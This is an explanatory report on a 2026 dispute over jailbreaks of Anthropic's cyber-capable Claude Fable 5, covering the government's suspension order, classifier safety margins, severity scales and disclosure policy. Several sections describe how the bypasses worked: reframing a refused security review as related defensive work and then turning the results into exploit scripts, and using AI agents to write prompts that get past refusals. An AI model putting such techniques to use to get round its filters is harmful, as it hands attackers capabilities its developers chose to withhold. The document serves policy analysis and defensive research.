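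On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong filters and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. A way past Fable's filters might therefore have given the public abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

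Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have stopped it from looking for. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought it up on a call with White House officials about another subject. Jassy repeated it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading company's models.

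On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Hours later, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to either model without approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on social media. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

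The government may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the seriousness of the bypass was only part of the reason for it.

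### What the bypass obtained

Anthropic's first defense was that the bypass achieved very little. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on June 12, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

On June 30, Anthropic published a fuller comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The company also disclosed that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

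Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but did closely related defensive work on it. The researchers then turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris concludes that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at protecting software.

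This is mainly an attack on Context, because the same work helps both the code's owner and an intruder. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, notes that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for them. The government's concern therefore had some basis, even if the examples in the report were minor.

Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match what Fable did in Amazon's test. It doesn't show whether the same technique would have got Fable to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. A tester could check this by using code with vulnerabilities that weaker models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a test of this kind. The bypass would be only a nuisance unless it also worked on these harder examples, in which case much of the government's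 alarm would have been justified.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that Mythos-class models are good, but "not uniquely good," at finding flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about the bypass.

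The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, belongs to the same department that imposed the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". That judgment concerns the safeguards as a whole, and a strong filter can still have one serious weakness.

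Other critics objected mainly to how the government made its decision. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the episode showed allies they could lose access to American models without warning. A legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

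### When a user overcomes only the refusals

A separate dispute began when someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used several AI agents to write prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

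Anthropic replied that Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which left the separate classifiers in place. It also said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Some confusion about which model wrote an answer is understandable, because Fable 5 automatically redirects sensitive requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

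Overcoming a model's refusal doesn't by itself defeat a filter. Any answers that came from Fable had passed its filters, but the filters failed only if an answer contained something they were meant to block. The content of the answers therefore matters more than how Pliny obtained them, and the public has mostly had to rely on Anthropic's description of what they said.

Anthropic's distinction is less reassuring on subjects that no classifier covers, where refusal training may be the main protection. Even where a classifier does apply, an attacker who can reliably get past the refusals has one less layer to defeat.

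### The safety margin

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behavior in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure applies to one specific technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle new versions of the strategy or repeated attempts. Anthropic says what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

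The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic had already accepted many such mistakes by giving Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than any earlier model. The margin is a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, so that a harmful request must be better disguised to get through.

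To see how a margin works, suppose a filter blocks any request that scores above 0.7 and gives a harmful request a score of 0.9. A disguise that lowers the score by 0.3 gets the request through at 0.6. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the filter blocks the disguised request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

A margin should work best against attacks developed on a different filter. As the earlier calculation for linear filters showed, such an attack usually lowers the second filter's score less than the first's, so even a modest margin may stop it. But an attacker who adapts to the filter itself can keep looking for a disguise that lowers the score further.

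A wide margin also makes reports of a bypass harder to interpret. A weak disguise may get only harmless requests past the filter, yet anyone can truthfully report it as a bypass. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 minor in this sense.

The margin is especially wide in cybersecurity because Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find, but not those that only Fable 5 can, as it explains in a later post. A filter on requests can hardly make this distinction, since nobody knows how hard a vulnerability is to find until someone has found it. Anthropic therefore also blocks a large fraction of the lower-risk searches. As rival models improve, Anthropic should permit Fable 5 to find more vulnerabilities.

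Moussouris objects to this tradeoff. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, so the new classifier mainly slows them down. Most of them will never qualify for access to Mythos, while attackers can use foreign or downloadable models. Her argument is strongest for tasks that those models do equally well, since blocking such tasks on Fable barely hinders an attacker, and weaker for abilities that only Fable has.

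### A scale for severity

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

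- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks, targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A capability gain score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but may not lower it.

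A hypothetical bypass gets a model to find one type of flaw in web software somewhat better than any public tool can. At first, an expert needs many attempts to make it work, and the person who found it has told only the developer.

| | When first reported | After someone posts an easy version online | After other public models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Moderate | Moderate | None |
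| Breadth | Low | Low | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | High |
| Discoverability | None | Full | Full |
| Result | A low total | A much higher total | CJS-0 |

The filter and the model are the same in all three columns. Anthropic gives a similar example about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found it then would have been serious, but one that finds it now would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects it.

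Adding the scores can give very different bypasses the same total. If all four axes use the same range, a bypass that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes totals 10, and so does one that scores 4 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. The first gives attackers a little help that is easy to get, while the second gives experts a lot of help. The assessor can raise the second bypass's level, but the result then depends on judgment rather than on the sum.

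The scale might not have settled the argument in June. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave attackers no new capability, so it would rate CJS-0. Officials who believed it gave attackers access to Mythos's abilities would have scored the capability gain much higher. But with the scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about the capability gain, and they could have tested for one by trying the technique on harder code.

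### Bypasses that affect several companies

None of the four axes measures transfer. Breadth counts only tasks, so a bypass that works on a single type of flaw scores low on breadth no matter how many companies' filters it defeats.

A bypass might even score lower because it transfers. Suppose one strategy gets past the filters of three companies whose models are equally capable. If each company counts the other two models as tools that attackers already have, all three could conclude that the bypass gives attackers nothing new. To prevent this, an assessor would have to compare the jailbroken model with what other models do while their safeguards are working. The draft includes public tools and weaker models in the baseline but does not specify how to treat equally capable models that the same bypass unlocks.

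An assessor could still raise the level on two of the draft's grounds. A strategy that exploits an assumption shared by many filters may take a long time to fix, and it may be more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses. But companies would first have to know that the strategy transfers, which requires someone to test it on more than one system.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a different scale and a way to find this out. Under the proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one with variations, and test it on models across the industry.

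| What an assessor would measure | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agentic tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
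| Whether it works on other companies' models | No axis | A separate test, not an axis |

Testing variations of the original text would show whether the strategy transfers even if that text doesn't. The testers would also need to check whether each operator meant to block the task. The open letter shows why, since other models could do the same work as Fable, but many of their developers allowed it. Those models' ability to do the work therefore didn't show that the Amazon technique defeated any other company's filter.

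### The weakest provider

The severity scale rates a single bypass after someone has found it, while FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a minimum for a company's defenses. To meet it, a company must ensure that no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks reliably obtains practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues claim only that a system that fails the standard lacks protections that other companies already use and have described publicly, not that a system that meets it is secure.

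Their main argument for a common minimum is that attackers can "shop around". If several models are good enough for a task, an attacker can choose whichever is cheapest to jailbreak:

cost to the attacker = lowest cost among the models capable of the task

Suppose that jailbreaking three equally capable models costs $100, $5,000 and $20,000. An attacker can choose the $100 model, so they still pay $100 if the company with the $20,000 model doubles the cost of jailbreaking it, but 30 times as much if the company with the $100 model raises that cost to $3,000. FAR.AI's test found differences of roughly this size between leading companies.

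The argument depends on which models can do the task. If only one model can find a certain kind of flaw, attackers can't switch to another, so its developer's filters matter a great deal. This is why Anthropic concentrates on abilities that only Fable has. That lead may be short. *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) quotes an essay in which security expert Bruce Schneier estimates that other leading models are no more than a few months behind and open-source models less than a year.

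Anthropic argues that a bypass is minor if attackers can get the same help from other companies' models, while FAR.AI treats the availability of that help as the problem. Both can be right, since withdrawing Fable 5 would do little about an ability that every competitor's model offers, but a higher standard for all models might do more. Jassy was concerned about every company's models, as Herrera and Nolan report it, which was closer to FAR.AI's position than the order that followed was.

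A minimum standard for hosted models doesn't bind people who download a model and run it without filters. The first version of FAR.AI's standard also leaves out adaptive attacks. Companies might all train their filters on the same listed jailbreaks, which could give the filters the same weaknesses. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defenses develop, which should reduce this risk.

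### Who should be told

When researchers find a flaw in software that several companies use, they usually tell all of those companies privately and give them time to fix it before publishing. This is harder with filters because researchers don't know which other filters share a weakness until they test them, and companies may close their accounts for testing. A company may also be unable to fix the weakness, especially if it is a Context weakness.

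FAR.AI gave leading developers an unredacted copy of its results before publishing a version without the details that attackers could use. This gave the companies with the weakest defenses a chance to improve them. Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can also request the full version, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A researcher who wants to share less could describe which assumption a strategy violates and withhold the text of the working attack. Each company could then check whether its own filters rely on that assumption.

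Reports often go to a single developer. Anthropic runs a program in which researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute worked directly with the company and found weaknesses in several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Its engineers then used these findings to improve the classifiers. Such reports help other companies only if someone passes on what the reports have in common.

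After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. Its published commitments don't include notifying competitors. Under CNAS's plan, CAISI and the NSA would coordinate information sharing across the government and authorize public disclosure. This could keep dangerous details private, but it would also let the government delay research that embarrassed it or a favored company. As a warning, Moussouris cites the 2013 international export controls on "intrusion software", which were so broad that they accidentally covered vulnerability reporting.

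None of these schemes has legal force. Anthropic called its scale an early draft, CNAS's plan is a proposal, and companies are free to ignore FAR.AI's standard. The White House launched a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in July, according to Luta Security, but the clearinghouse coordinates repairs to software rather than to AI filters.

The government has continued to involve itself in model releases. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It also cites a report that CAISI and the NSA would help set and monitor standards for new models. By August, the White House was discussing secret safety measures with companies, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026), while lawmakers criticized the administration's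 approach as "ad-hoc".

CAISI may not be ready for the role CNAS proposes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. If CAISI rated the next bypass under those conditions, outsiders would have little way to check whether the rating reflected the technical evidence or the administration's wishes.
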